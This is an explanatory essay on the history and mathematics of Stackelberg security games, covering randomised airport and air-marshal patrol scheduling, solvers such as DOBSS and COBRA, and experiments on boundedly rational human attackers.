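# How security games moved from perfectly rational to boundedly rational attackers

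## Patrol scheduling as a game between a defender and an attacker

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards to protect every target, and an attacker, who wants to strike one of them. Security agencies have used these models to schedule patrols since August 2007, when police at Los Angeles International Airport began using one to help place road checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshal Service followed in 2009, and the US Coast Guard later adopted its own system. An and Tambe list these uses, along with trials on the Los Angeles metro and in wildlife parks, in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*.

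The game is simple enough to work through by hand, but predicting the attacker is hard. The designers of the first systems assumed an attacker who always finds and attacks his best target. Experiments with human players cast doubt on that assumption, so researchers turned to models of attackers who make mistakes, and later to models fitted to records of real attacks. The choice of model matters because a schedule that is ideal against one attacker can be poor against another, as an example with two targets and one guard shows.

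### Why the guards move at random and the defender moves first

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of an airport with six terminals and four teams of bomb-sniffing dogs. At any moment, at least two terminals have no dog. If the dogs keep to a fixed rota, an attacker who watches the airport for a few weeks can learn which terminals have no dog, and when. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) starts from this weakness, that an attacker can exploit any allocation he can predict. If the schedule is drawn at random each day, he can watch for as long as he likes and still not know where the dogs will be tomorrow.

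The terminals at Los Angeles differ in size and passenger load. If the defender sends the dogs to each with equal probability, an attacker who knows this will attack the one where he gains the most. The defender should therefore visit some terminals more often than others. How much more often depends on how the attacker will react, so she needs a model of him.

Security researchers settled on the Stackelberg game, which economists first used to study a market where one of two firms sets its output before the other. One player commits to a strategy, and the other observes it and responds. The defender goes first because she cannot really hide her habits. As An and Tambe describe it, she may run the same randomised schedule for months, while the attacker plans a single attack after studying the schedule. A game in which both sides move at once would leave out that surveillance.

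The defender commits to the odds and keeps the day's postings to herself. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses the difference between revealing the odds and revealing the postings. If the attacker could see each draw before he moved, randomising would gain the defender nothing over the best fixed posting. The benefit depends on the attacker knowing how often a guard stands at each door but not whether one stands there today. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, showed that a player who can commit to odds in this way does at least as well in equilibrium as she would if both sides moved at the same time.

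### Targets, payoffs and coverage

In a Stackelberg security game, the attacker picks one target from a list. Each target has two payoffs for each player, one if the attack meets a guard and one if it does not. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, the defender gets 5 and the attacker gets −10 if a guard is present, while the defender gets −20 and the attacker gets 30 if not. These numbers are utilities, which measure how much each side cares about an outcome, so they need not be in dollars or lives. The model's one firm restriction is that a guard at a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker there.

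The payoffs also depend on nothing except which target the attacker hits and whether a guard is there. A dog in terminal 3 makes no difference to an attack on terminal 5. That saves a great deal of work. There are about 17 trillion ways to post 10 guards among 100 targets, but the planner does not need to distinguish them all. She needs only the probability that each target has a guard when the attack comes. This is the coverage probability, written x_i for target i, and a full set of coverage probabilities is the defender's plan. The expected utilities of the two players, if the attacker hits target i, are then weighted averages:

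U_i = x_i × (attacker's payoff, guard present) + (1 − x_i) × (attacker's payoff, no guard)

D_i = x_i × (defender's payoff, guard present) + (1 − x_i) × (defender's payoff, no guard)

With the payoffs above and a guard present half the time, U_i is 10 and D_i is −7.5.

The usual solution to the game is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines by three conditions. The attacker responds to any plan by choosing a target with the highest U_i. If several targets tie, he breaks the tie in the defender's favour by choosing the one with the best D_i. The defender anticipates these responses and commits to the plan that leaves her best off.

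A perfectly rational attacker, as the term is used here, always attacks a target with the highest U_i. He has to learn the defender's plan but not what she wants. The defender has the harder task, since she must know his payoffs to predict what he will do.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard stands at target 1 with probability x and at target 2 the rest of the time. The payoffs are these:

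| | Target 1, guard present | Target 1, no guard | Target 2, guard present | Target 2, no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | −2 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| Defender | 0 | −5 | 0 | −10 |

The attacker would rather hit target 1, but the defender is much more worried about an attack on target 2. Target 1 might be a famous monument that is nearly empty, and target 2 an office block full of people. Such mismatches are common. Korzhyk and colleagues cite earlier work on terrorism which found that an attacker may value the propaganda from a target far more than the defender does.

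Target 1 has coverage x and target 2 has coverage 1 − x, so

U_1 = −2x + 8(1 − x) = 8 − 10x

U_2 = −2(1 − x) + 4x = 6x − 2

D_1 = −5(1 − x)

D_2 = −10x

The defender does badly with a fixed posting. If the guard always stands at target 1, the attacker goes to target 2 and the defender loses 10. If the guard always stands at target 2, the attacker goes to target 1 and she loses 5. Even choosing the guard's post by coin toss each morning (x = 0.5) reduces her expected loss to 2.5, because the attacker then expects 3 from target 1 and 1 from target 2, so he attacks target 1.

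The defender can find her best plan by taking each target in turn and working out how well she can do while keeping that target the attacker's best choice. Conitzer describes this as the general way to solve such games, with one small optimisation problem for each possible attacker action. Target 1 is the attacker's best choice when 8 − 10x is at least 6x − 2, which means x is at most 0.625. Within that range, more coverage of target 1 cuts the defender's loss there, so she sets x to 0.625 and gets D_1 = −5 × 0.375 = −1.875. Target 2 is his best choice when x is at least 0.625. She then wants x as low as possible, so she again sets it to 0.625 and gets D_2 = −6.25. The smaller loss is 1.875, so the equilibrium plan is x = 0.625, with a predicted attack on target 1.

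At exactly this plan, however, U_1 and U_2 both equal 1.75, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either target. The defender gets −1.875 only if he chooses target 1. If he chooses target 2, she gets −6.25, more than three times the loss she planned for.

### How much weight the tie can bear

It seems strange to assume that a terrorist will break ties in the defender's favour. The standard defence is that she can make him strictly prefer the target she would rather he attacked, with only a small increase in her expected loss. If she lowers x from 0.625 to 0.62, the attacker expects 1.80 from target 1 and 1.72 from target 2, so he strictly prefers target 1, and her expected loss rises only from 1.875 to 1.90.

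The convention also has a technical reason. If the attacker broke ties against the defender, as in the weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the game might have no solution. In the example, the defender's result would improve as x rose toward 0.625, but drop to −6.25 at 0.625 itself. She could get as close to −1.875 as she liked without ever reaching it, so no plan would be best.

Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, found a gap in the standard argument for assuming that an attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. The argument assumes that the defender can slightly reduce coverage of one target without affecting the others. Often she cannot. An air marshal who flies out has to fly back, for example, so his flights must be scheduled together. In one of their examples there are four targets, one guard and four permitted patrols.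 The equilibrium plan uses three of the patrols a third of the time each, and the defender expects to lose 1/3. But no nearby plan makes the attacker strictly prefer the target she wants him to hit, and the best she can bring about by small adjustments is a loss of about 2/3. A quite different plan, which splits the guard almost evenly between two of the patrols, holds the loss to about 1/2. Ties are also common, because an efficient algorithm avoids assigning more guards to a target than it needs, and in most cases that leaves the attacker with several equally good targets.

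Guo and colleagues still assume an attacker who never errs. In the two-target game, where the defender can adjust x freely, the standard defence works against such an attacker but is much less reassuring against a person. At x = 0.62, the defender relies on the attacker to notice that his expected payoff is 1.80 from target 1 and 1.72 from target 2. If he chooses target 2 by mistake, his payoff falls by 0.08 and hers by 4.30. She can widen the gap between his payoffs to a full unit by cutting x to 0.5625, but she then has to accept an expected loss of about 2.19.

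This fragility extends beyond the example's numbers. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that in a Stackelberg game with randomly drawn payoffs, with probability one the best commitment is either a fixed action or a randomised plan to which the attacker has another reply that is equally good for him but worse for the defender. Real security games do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because the same few payoffs recur across many different postings of the guards. Still, the two-target game behaves as the theorem predicts, and randomising is the main reason for using security games. Bulinski and colleagues add that moving slightly away from the tie does not solve the problem if the attacker sometimes settles for a little less than his best.

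The tie also explains why the defender gains by moving first. If both sides chose at the same time and the attacker always hit target 1, the defender would always guard it, and the attacker would then want to switch to target 2. The only stable arrangement has the defender guarding target 1 with probability 0.625, as before, while the attacker hits target 1 two times in three and target 2 one time in three. Moving first improves the defender's expected result from −3.33 to −1.875 only because the attacker, who is indifferent between the targets, now always chooses the one that is better for her.

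The two plans match because of a general result. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, every equilibrium plan is also a best plan for the game in which both sides move at once. They take this as reassurance for a defender who does not know whether the attacker has been watching, and they are right as far as the choice of plan goes. But their proof shows that an equilibrium plan minimizes the attacker's best expected utility, which does not depend on the defender's own losses. If her loss at an unguarded target 2 rises from 10 to 1,000, the equilibrium plan stays at x = 0.625, and her expected loss if he attacks target 2 becomes 625.

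### Planning for the worst

A defender who doubts these assumptions can plan for the worst-case attacker, who hits whichever target hurts her most, regardless of his own gain. She chooses the plan whose lowest D_i is highest, called the maximin plan. In the example, raising x reduces her loss at target 1 and increases it at target 2, so her worst loss is smallest when the two are equal. Solving 5(1 − x) = 10x gives x = 1/3, and her expected loss is then 3.33 whichever target he attacks.

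That calculation doesn't use the attacker's payoffs, which is an advantage because the defender usually has to guess them. But if the attacker is perfectly rational, she does worse than under the equilibrium plan. At x = 1/3, his expected payoff is 4.67 from target 1 and 0 from target 2, so he attacks target 1. She then loses 3.33, compared with 1.875 under the equilibrium plan.

The defender's better plan depends on how often the attacker would hit target 2 under the equilibrium plan. If he does so with probability p, she loses 1.875 + 4.375p on average under that plan. The two plans are equally good at p = 1/3, so she should prefer the equilibrium plan below that and the maximin plan above it. If the attacker is indifferent between the targets and tosses a coin, p is 1/2, which is above 1/3, and she loses 4.06 on average under the equilibrium plan.

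### When a rational attacker is also the worst one

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a plan built for a perfectly rational attacker does at least as well against a less capable one, though this need not hold in other games. If the example is changed so that D_1 = −U_1 and D_2 = −U_2, the equilibrium plan is still x = 0.625, but it is now also the maximin plan, and the defender loses 1.75 whichever target the attacker hits. Under any other plan, an attacker who picks the worse target for himself picks the better one for the defender, so his mistakes can only help her. Conitzer traces this agreement between the two plans to the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

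Some security models are zero-sum by design. In *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games*, for instance, an attacker travels through a network towards a target, and if he reaches it, the defender loses exactly what he gains. But Korzhyk and colleagues note that the games behind deployed systems are not zero-sum. In such games, the coverage that minimizes the attacker's payoff can differ from the coverage that maximizes the defender's worst-case payoff. They give an example with one guard and three targets that the attacker values equally, where the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 for catching him at each and nothing otherwise. To minimize the attacker's payoff, the defender covers each target a third of the time. To maximize her own worst-case payoff, she covers them 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time, with the most coverage where a capture is worth least to her.

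In a game that is not zero-sum, a rational attacker can still be the worst one for the defender under a particular plan, but this is not guaranteed. In the two-target game with x = 0.2, target 1 is both the attacker's best choice and the defender's largest loss. At the equilibrium plan, however, the defender loses 1.875 if he attacks target 1, as he is supposed to, and 6.25 if he attacks target 2.

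### Three assumptions about the attacker

Since 2007, planners have made three kinds of assumption about the attacker, sometimes in combination. They can assume that he chooses optimally and attacks the target with the highest U_i, which requires good estimates of his payoffs. They can assume that he makes whichever attack is worst for the defender, which requires only the defender's payoffs but ignores anything his preferences might reveal. Or they can make a behavioural assumption, that he favours better targets but errs in a describable way. The best-known version is quantal response, in which he attacks better targets more often but not exclusively. Behavioural assumptions require evidence of how people choose, from experiments or records of attacks.

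Each assumption about the attacker leads to a different plan for the same two targets. In the crudest behavioural model, the attacker ignores the payoffs and picks a target by tossing a coin. Against him the defender does best by never leaving target 2, because she loses more from an attack there. The table gives her expected result under each plan.

| Plan | He hits target 1 | He hits target 2 | He tosses a coin |
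|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, x = 0.625 | −1.875 | −6.25 | −4.06 |
| Maximin, x = 1/3 | −3.33 | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| Best against a coin-tosser, x = 0 | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

The plan in the bottom row shows that a behavioural assumption can also hurt the defender badly if it is wrong. If the attacker is perfectly rational, he sees that nobody ever guards target 1, so he attacks it every time and the defender loses 5.

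Pita and colleagues separate three things that a defender may not know about an attacker: whether he will choose well, how accurately he has observed the schedule, and what he wants. The algorithms in use when they wrote could handle uncertainty about what he wants, by assigning probabilities to several types of attacker, but assumed that he chose and observed perfectly. How much this matters probably varies with the kind of crime. An and Tambe expect terrorists who target airports to plan carefully and be highly strategic. They expect poachers, who strike repeatedly at lower stakes, to watch less closely and choose less well, and thieves who snatch phones on the metro to act less strategically still. Poaching and theft also produce plenty of records, from which a defender can learn how the offenders behave. Attacks on airports are rare, so the agencies that first adopted security games had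 very little data to check whether their attacker was as rational as they assumed.

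## 2007–2010: Airport and air marshal schedules that assume an optimal attacker

Until August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport ran one road checkpoint a day and left it in place all day. They rotated it among the inbound roads in a fixed order that ignored which roads led to the more valuable targets. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes this routine as the baseline for ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), the program that replaced it.

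Researchers at the University of Southern California built ARMOR after the police at Los Angeles International Airport asked for a way to randomise their schedules. The police began using it for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols in the terminals that November. ARMOR assumes a perfectly rational attacker, as do the two systems the group built next, IRIS for the Federal Air Marshal Service and GUARDS for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security screening at US airports.

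### What the police supplied

In the checkpoint game, the targets are the roads into the airport. The attacker picks a road or stays away, and the defender picks which roads get checkpoints. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains that police staff entered the number of checkpoints available, the length of each time slot, the number of days to cover and traffic figures by time of day. The program solved a separate game for each slot and chose that slot's checkpoints at random, with the probabilities given by the solution.

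The payoffs were harder to get. The researchers interviewed police experts to estimate what the police cared about. Each payoff reflects the chance that a checkpoint on a given road would catch the attacker, the damage he could do by that route, and his capability. Heavy traffic lowers a checkpoint's value because it makes the attacker harder to spot. The team made the game non-zero-sum because an attacker may gain from the publicity even if the police catch him.

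Staff could override the schedule by forcing a checkpoint at a given time, forbidding one, or requiring at least one within a set of slots. Suppose there are two checkpoints for roads A, B and C, and the solution puts them at A and B 70% of the time and at each of the other pairs 15% of the time. If an officer forbids C, the checkpoints always go to A and B, and the schedule is no longer random. An officer with a tip-off may have good reason to do that once, but frequent overrides would undo the randomization. The program therefore displayed a warning when someone forced a very unlikely posting or forbade a very likely one, but left the decision to the staff.

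According to Taylor and colleagues, the staff did not change the recommended schedules in practice. But officers found the first dog schedules too detailed and preferred a looser version that let them respond to events.

### Several types of attacker

An airport faces smugglers and petty criminals as well as terrorists, and the police cannot tell in advance which will turn up. ARMOR handles this with a Bayesian game, in which the attacker belongs to one of several types, each with its own payoffs. The attacker knows his type, but the defender knows only how likely each one is. Pita and colleagues give an example with a 20% chance of facing a well-financed attacker who could do great damage and an 80% chance of facing an amateur. The police wanted at least four types, though the number in use at the airport was confidential.

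In the two-target game, the defender's best plan depends on how common each type of attacker is. Suppose a second type has the first type's payoffs with the targets swapped, gaining 8 from an unguarded target 2 and 4 from an unguarded target 1, while the defender's payoffs stay the same. If all attackers are of the first type, her best plan guards target 1 with probability 0.625, and her expected loss is 1.875. If one attacker in five is of the second type, the best probability is still 0.625, but the second type attacks target 2 and her expected loss rises to 2.75. Once the second type makes up more than two attackers in seven, the best probability drops abruptly to 0.375, where both types attack target 1 and her expected loss is 3.125.

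The plan moves between the two values in jumps because the best commitment usually sits at a point where some type is indifferent between targets, and it stays there until a change in the weights makes another such point better. This probably explains why, when Pita and colleagues tested ARMOR with two checkpoints and two attacker types, the plan stayed the same as the probability of one type went from 0.1 to 0.9 and changed only at the extremes. They took this as a sign that the weights need not be exact. Their reading is fair, but they held each type's payoffs fixed and assumed that both types always choose their best target.

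### How DOBSS finds the best plan

If the defender faces one type of attacker, she solves one small optimisation problem for each choice he could make. With several types, she solves one for every combination of their choices, so 4 types with 8 options each require 4,096 problems. ARMOR's solver, DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), replaces these with a single problem. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) describes the method and proves that it gives the same answer.

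The solver has three kinds of unknown. The first is the defender's plan, written as the probability w_s that she uses posting s. The second is each type's choice, written as q_lj, which is 1 if type l attacks target j and 0 if he does not. Each type attacks exactly one target, or takes the option of staying away. The third is a_l, the most that type l can get under the plan. If p_l is the probability of type l, the solver looks for the values that make the defender's expected result as large as possible:

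maximise the sum, over all types l and targets j, of p_l × q_lj × D_lj

Here D_lj is the defender's expected utility if type l attacks target j. Left alone, the solver would cheat by sending every type to whichever target hurts the defender least. One constraint, repeated for every type and target, prevents this:

0 ≤ a_l − U_lj ≤ (1 − q_lj) × M

U_lj is type l's expected utility from attacking target j, and M is a number larger than any possible gap between payoffs. The left-hand inequality makes a_l at least as large as the utility of every target. The right-hand one limits how far a_l can exceed U_lj. If the attacker does not attack target j, q_lj is 0 and the limit is M, which is too large to have any effect. If he does, q_lj is 1 and the limit is 0, so a_l must equal U_lj. Together, the inequalities allow him to attack only a target with the highest expected utility.

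In the two-target game with x = 0.5, the attacker expects 3 from target 1 and 1 from target 2. The solver cannot send him to target 2, because a would have to be at least 3 and also equal to 1. At x = 0.625 he expects 1.75 from both targets, so the constraint permits either choice. The solver picks target 1 because that gives the defender the better result. The program therefore needs no separate constraint to make the attacker break ties in her favour.

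The objective still multiplies two unknowns, because D_lj depends on the plan and is multiplied by q_lj. Paruchuri and colleagues replace each product w_s × q_lj with a new variable, the probability that the defender uses posting s while type l attacks target j. Further constraints make these variables add up to the same plan for every type, since the defender cannot tailor her postings to an attacker she has not identified. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints but requires some unknowns to be whole numbers. Commercial software can solve it.

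DOBSS saves time by keeping the attacker types separate. Earlier exact methods merged them into one attacker, each of whose actions specified what every type would do. Merging is unnecessary because the merged attacker's utility is a weighted sum of the types' utilities, which is largest when each type maximizes his own. With 4 types and 8 options, DOBSS needs 32 yes-or-no variables. In the worst case it may still have to check all 4,096 combinations, but solvers for such problems usually rule out most of them early. Pita and colleagues tested it on a week of dog-patrol games, each with 784 possible postings. The earlier method could not solve games with more than two attacker types in 20 minutes, while DOBSS solved games with four types within 80 seconds.

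### Air marshals and the problem of scale

DOBSS was fast enough for one airport, but not for the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some of the tens of thousands of commercial flights each day. *IRIS* (2009), by Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, describes a system that uses a different solver, ERASER-C, which works with the probability that each flight is covered instead of complete assignments of marshals to flights.

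Because a marshal who flies out has to fly back, IRIS lists the tours he could fly and assigns a probability to each. The attacker still chooses a single flight. Tsai and colleagues illustrate why this difference matters with four flights that marshals can cover only in pairs, A with B and C with D. A and B are of medium value, C is very valuable and D is worth almost nothing. An attacker who can choose any single flight would choose C. If he had to choose a pair, the two pairs might look equally good to him, and the defender would split her marshals evenly between them.

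The number of payoffs was another difficulty. One week of flights between the United States and a single foreign region came to 2,571, and entering four payoffs for each would have required 10,284 numbers. IRIS instead took 114 values as input, describing attributes such as the cities, aircraft and flight paths, and used a formula to combine them into payoffs for each flight. Staff could still correct individual flights by hand. This made the system usable, but the payoffs depended on a formula for what attackers want, applied to thousands of flights that no one had assessed individually.

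In tests with real flights and randomly chosen payoffs, IRIS produced a week's schedule within 15 minutes. On the full region, by the model's own measure, spreading the marshals evenly did 19% worse than IRIS, and weighting flights by value did 9% worse. Weighting by value ignores how the attacker will react once he has seen the weights. The air marshals were still reviewing the program in December 2008 and began limited use in October 2009.

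### Threats that go around the guards

The earlier games treated a target as either covered or not, but TSA officers at more than 400 airports can carry out hundreds of kinds of security activity. They might screen passengers in an area while nobody checks the luggage or patrols the perimeter, and an attacker can choose a method that avoids whatever they are doing.

In *GUARDS* (2011), by Pita, Tambe and colleagues, the attacker chooses an area and which security activities there to get around, and each one he gets around lowers his payoff. The defender therefore has to randomise over activities as well as places. If the model treated extra activities only as reducing the chance that an attack succeeds, she would always start with the most effective activity, and an attacker could plan around it.

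The number of combinations could reach 10 trillion or more. The team reduced it by grouping activities that protect the same area and are equally hard to avoid. If the defender chooses among the activities in a group with equal probability, it makes no difference which one the attacker prepares for. DOBSS could solve the smaller game, so the team did not need a new solver for each airport.

ARMOR had relied on interviews with the police at one airport, which was not feasible to repeat at 400. For GUARDS, TSA headquarters therefore defined the areas, standard activities and scoring rules, and each airport answered set questions about its own areas, such as how many people an attack might kill. In 2011 the TSA was testing GUARDS at one undisclosed airport. Pita and colleagues found that small details could undermine users' trust. An early version cut the decimals off its percentages, and when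 the totals fell short of 100%, some users concluded that the program was leaving officers idle.

### Why planners started with an optimal attacker

The designers needed a model of how attackers respond to patrols, but they had almost no data to build one from. Taylor and colleagues contrast airport security with credit-card fraud, where companies have records of many known attacks, can often tell afterwards which alarms were false, and can try several defences at once. Airport police had no comparable series of attacks to study, and they kept the relevant arrest figures confidential. The designers therefore could not estimate how often or how badly attackers err, but they could ask experts for payoffs.

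Planning from past incidents would not have solved the problem even with better records. Tsai and colleagues discuss an earlier method that sends patrols where incidents have been most frequent. They object that an intelligent attacker would notice and move to thinly guarded places, so the frequencies would no longer hold once the police acted on them. The assumption of an optimal attacker was crude, but it accounted for this reaction.

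The assumption also fitted the attacker whom the police feared most. Police had arrested several people for plotting against the Los Angeles airport, and an attacker who spends months on one operation has time to watch the checkpoints. The assumption also kept the computation tractable, because "he picks the best target" can be written as a simple constraint, which is central to DOBSS. Modeling a quantal-response attacker would introduce exponentials and make the program nonlinear.

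Agencies also wanted schedules they could defend to their superiors. According to Pita and colleagues, the TSA might be unable to justify a schedule that came without a guarantee, and even a proof that it was close to optimal might not be enough. Researchers had assumed that fast methods with good average results would be enough. They could guarantee that ARMOR's schedules made the best use of a fixed number of officers only if the payoffs were right and the attacker picked his best target. Deployed systems assumed an optimal attacker until PROTECT, the Coast Guard's port-patrol scheduler, allowed for one who makes mistakes.

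### What the evaluations tested

Taylor and colleagues ask what evidence could show that a system like ARMOR helps. They sort possible tests by type, from mathematical analysis through laboratory studies to live exercises, and compare their cost and accuracy. The number of attacks and the damage they do matter most, but these can rarely be measured, so evaluators have to rely on substitutes such as attacks foiled or expert opinion.

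ARMOR's schedules beat evenly spread ones in mathematical tests. With one checkpoint and a 90% chance of the second attacker type, its plan gave the police an expected result of −1.72, compared with −2.11 for choosing roads with equal probability. The gap was larger for dogs. On one Friday, three dogs on ARMOR's schedule scored 1.37, while six dogs spread evenly scored −1.47. But these scores assume the same attacker and payoffs that ARMOR was designed for, and the best plan under those assumptions will always score at least as well as any other. The tests therefore measure how much the weighting helps if the model is right, but they give no evidence that the model is right.

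Taylor and colleagues tested one assumption by multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The plans for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the plan for two barely changed. They present this as some evidence of robustness, but warn that changes in payoffs can in general alter the schedule arbitrarily. The evidence is weak because the equilibrium plan in the two-target game also does not depend on the defender's losses, however large.

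They also tested the tie-breaking assumption, which matters a great deal in the two-target game. They compared attackers who break ties in the police's favour, at random and against the police, using one to six dogs and running 161 trials for each number of dogs. The results hardly differed, so the convention seems to have been harmless for the dog patrols. But all three attackers still chose an optimal target, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who settle for second best.

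In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, including one that found 16 handguns, 4 rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) add that the police reported more arrests for drugs and concealed weapons after the system was introduced. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate, though they call the data inconclusive.

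The second judgement is safer. Nobody knows how many weapons got through, so the share that the checkpoints caught cannot be calculated. A driver with a gun in the car also may not be an attacker who studied the checkpoints before choosing a road. And a larger security budget had allowed the police to run several checkpoints at a time instead of one, which would probably have produced more arrests under any schedule. Pita, Jain and colleagues had already conceded in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008) that the arrests did not come from a controlled experiment.

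Experts reviewed ARMOR favourably. The airport's assistant police chief told a congressional hearing that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, partly because of the system, and a team of Israeli transport-security specialists judged it a key part of the airport's defences. These reviewers would probably have noticed an obvious flaw, and they could see that the new schedule clearly improved on the old fixed rota. But they were no better placed than the researchers to predict how an attacker would respond to it.

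The system's most important effect may have been deterrence, but measuring that would mean counting attacks that never happened. Switching the system on and off on different days would make a cleaner test, but Taylor and colleagues consider it impractical at best and unethical at worst. Mock attacks by security staff are expensive and can be dangerous for the staff, and one exercise proves little. However, the researchers could cheaply test whether people who know the odds and the payoffs choose the best target, and they had begun to do so with paid volunteers.

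## 2009–2011: Experiments in which human players do not choose the best target

The volunteers were engineering students at the University of Southern California. In the easiest version of the experiment, a computer showed them how often the defender guarded each target and the payoffs for attacking it, and they chose one to attack. If many of them still did not choose the best target, it would be hard to trust schedules that rely on a real attacker choosing it.

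Pita and colleagues ran the experiment to test a possible replacement for DOBSS, the solver behind ARMOR. The new program, COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption), drops DOBSS's assumptions that the attacker always picks his best target and that he knows the coverage probabilities exactly.

### Guarding every near-best target

The planner sets a margin, ε, and assumes that the attacker might choose any target whose expected utility is within ε of the best he can get. She then prepares for an attack on whichever of those targets would hurt her most.

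This takes only a small change to the constraint that makes the attacker choose his best target in DOBSS. Let a be the attacker's highest expected utility, and let q_j be 1 if target j is in the near-best set and 0 if not. For every target, COBRA requires

ε × (1 − q_j) ≤ a − U_j ≤ ε + (1 − q_j) × M

where M is again a very large number. If q_j is 0, the left-hand inequality requires target j to be worse than the best target by at least ε. If q_j is 1, the right-hand one requires it to be worse by no more than ε. The solver therefore cannot leave a target out of the set just because an attack there would be costly. Another constraint caps the defender's result at the lowest D_j in the set, and the solver makes that result as high as it can.

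In the two-target game, target 1 is worth 10 − 16x more to the attacker than target 2. Suppose ε is 2. If x is below 0.5, the difference is more than 2, so only target 1 is in the near-best set and the defender loses 5(1 − x), which falls as x rises. If x is between 0.5 and 0.75, both targets are in the set, and she loses at least 5 if the attacker chooses target 2. If x is above 0.75, only target 2 is in the set, and she loses at least 7.5. She therefore does best with x just under 0.5, which limits her loss to about 2.5 against any near-best response.

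Against a perfectly rational attacker, she does worse than under the equilibrium plan, where she would lose only 1.875. But the equilibrium plan fails if he is indifferent and picks the wrong target, whereas this one fails only if he gives up more than 2 points. Her payoff still drops suddenly at that margin, since at x = 0.5 she loses 5 if he gives up slightly more than 2 points.

COBRA's plan therefore depends heavily on ε. With ε at 0, COBRA gives the equilibrium plan, and in this game any ε above about 4.67 gives the maximin plan. Pita and colleagues prove that in any game COBRA gives the maximin plan once ε is more than twice the attacker's largest payoff in absolute value. For the experiment they set ε to 2.5, which put three or four of the eight targets in the set the attacker might choose from. They chose that value partly to get plans clearly different from those of DOBSS and maximin,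 and left a better method of choosing ε to later work.

### Leaning towards equal odds

The other change concerns what the attacker believes. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of possible events tend to treat them as equally likely, and that they move away from this starting point slowly as evidence comes in. COBRA represents the tendency, called anchoring, with a number α between 0 and 1:

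believed probability = α × (equal probability) + (1 − α) × (true probability)

An attacker has an α of 1 if he has seen no patrols and 0 if he knows the defender's plan exactly. The attacker chooses his target using the probabilities he believes, but the defender's losses depend on the true ones.

Pita and colleagues argue against assuming that the attacker updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, because people don't reason that way. They also object on practical grounds that a Bayesian model would require the police to know which patrols the attacker saw. The police can't know that, though they may have some idea of whether he watched a lot or a little.

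A defender can exploit anchoring. In the two-target game with α = 0.5, if she guards target 1 with probability 0.75, the attacker believes the probability is 0.625. This makes him indifferent between the targets, and if he attacks target 1, she loses only 1.25. But if he has watched more carefully than she thought, he expects a payoff of 0.5 from target 1 and 2.5 from target 2, so he attacks target 2 and she loses 7.5. At α = 1, he has seen nothing and attacks target 1 whatever she does, so she leaves the guard there permanently.

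### What the students did

The students played a game in which three pirates guarded treasure behind eight doors, which stood for the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport. Each student tried to open a door with no pirate behind it. The screen showed both sides' payoffs for each door. The researchers used four sets of payoffs. One was zero-sum, and in the other three, a small departure from the predicted choice would greatly reduce the defender's payoff.

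Each student saw either nothing of the defender's plan, five or twenty sample postings of the pirates, or the exact coverage probabilities. The researchers compared six plans: DOBSS, maximin, equal probabilities for every posting, and three versions of COBRA. One version left out anchoring, one adjusted α to the number of postings the student saw, and one always kept α at the value for five postings. Forty students played each combination. They started with $8, won or lost 15 cents a point, and took home $13.09 on average. In total, 218 people played 2,960 games, counting those in a later round.

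DOBSS did worst on the first set of payoffs. The defender would have averaged 0.39 points if DOBSS's assumptions had held, but she averaged −2.19 against students who knew the exact coverage probabilities. The maximin plan gives her at least −1.63 whichever door the student opens, so it was bound to do better. COBRA with a fixed α averaged −0.33.

The published payoffs and plans show that DOBSS went wrong by relying on the student to choose door 7. Under its plan, six of the eight doors were worth about 1.4 points to him, and the other two gave him a guaranteed point because no pirate ever guarded them. He had almost no reason to prefer one door to another, but the defender's expected result was 0.39 if he chose door 7, −4.57 if he chose door 8 and −5 if he chose door 1. Five of the 40 students chose door 7, which is the number random choice would produce on average.

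A perfectly rational attacker would also have been indifferent among the six doors, so many of these students weren't making a mistake. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the tie-breaking convention than against rationality. COBRA protects against both unfavorable tie-breaking and imperfect rationality, so its margin over DOBSS in this game doesn't show which mattered more.

When the students had seen some of the defender's plan, COBRA with a fixed α beat every other plan on the pooled results for the two most dangerous sets of payoffs (p ≤ 0.033). When they had seen nothing, COBRA with α = 1 beat DOBSS in all three games that were not zero-sum. In the second set of payoffs, the defender's average payoff rose from −1.46 with α = 0 to 0.70 with α = 1. But the plan with α = 1 always put the pirates at doors 1, 4 and 7, so an airport could use such a plan only if nobody ever observed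 the guards.

In the third set, where departures from the predicted choice reduced the defender's payoff least, the comparisons between DOBSS and COBRA after five and twenty postings were inconclusive. When the students knew the exact probabilities, DOBSS beat every other plan significantly, averaging −1.5. COBRA with α set to 0.5 then averaged −1.35 with forty new students, but the researchers had chosen this α after seeing the earlier results. In the zero-sum game, DOBSS, maximin and COBRA without anchoring all produce the same plan, and anchoring gave a significant gain only after five postings.

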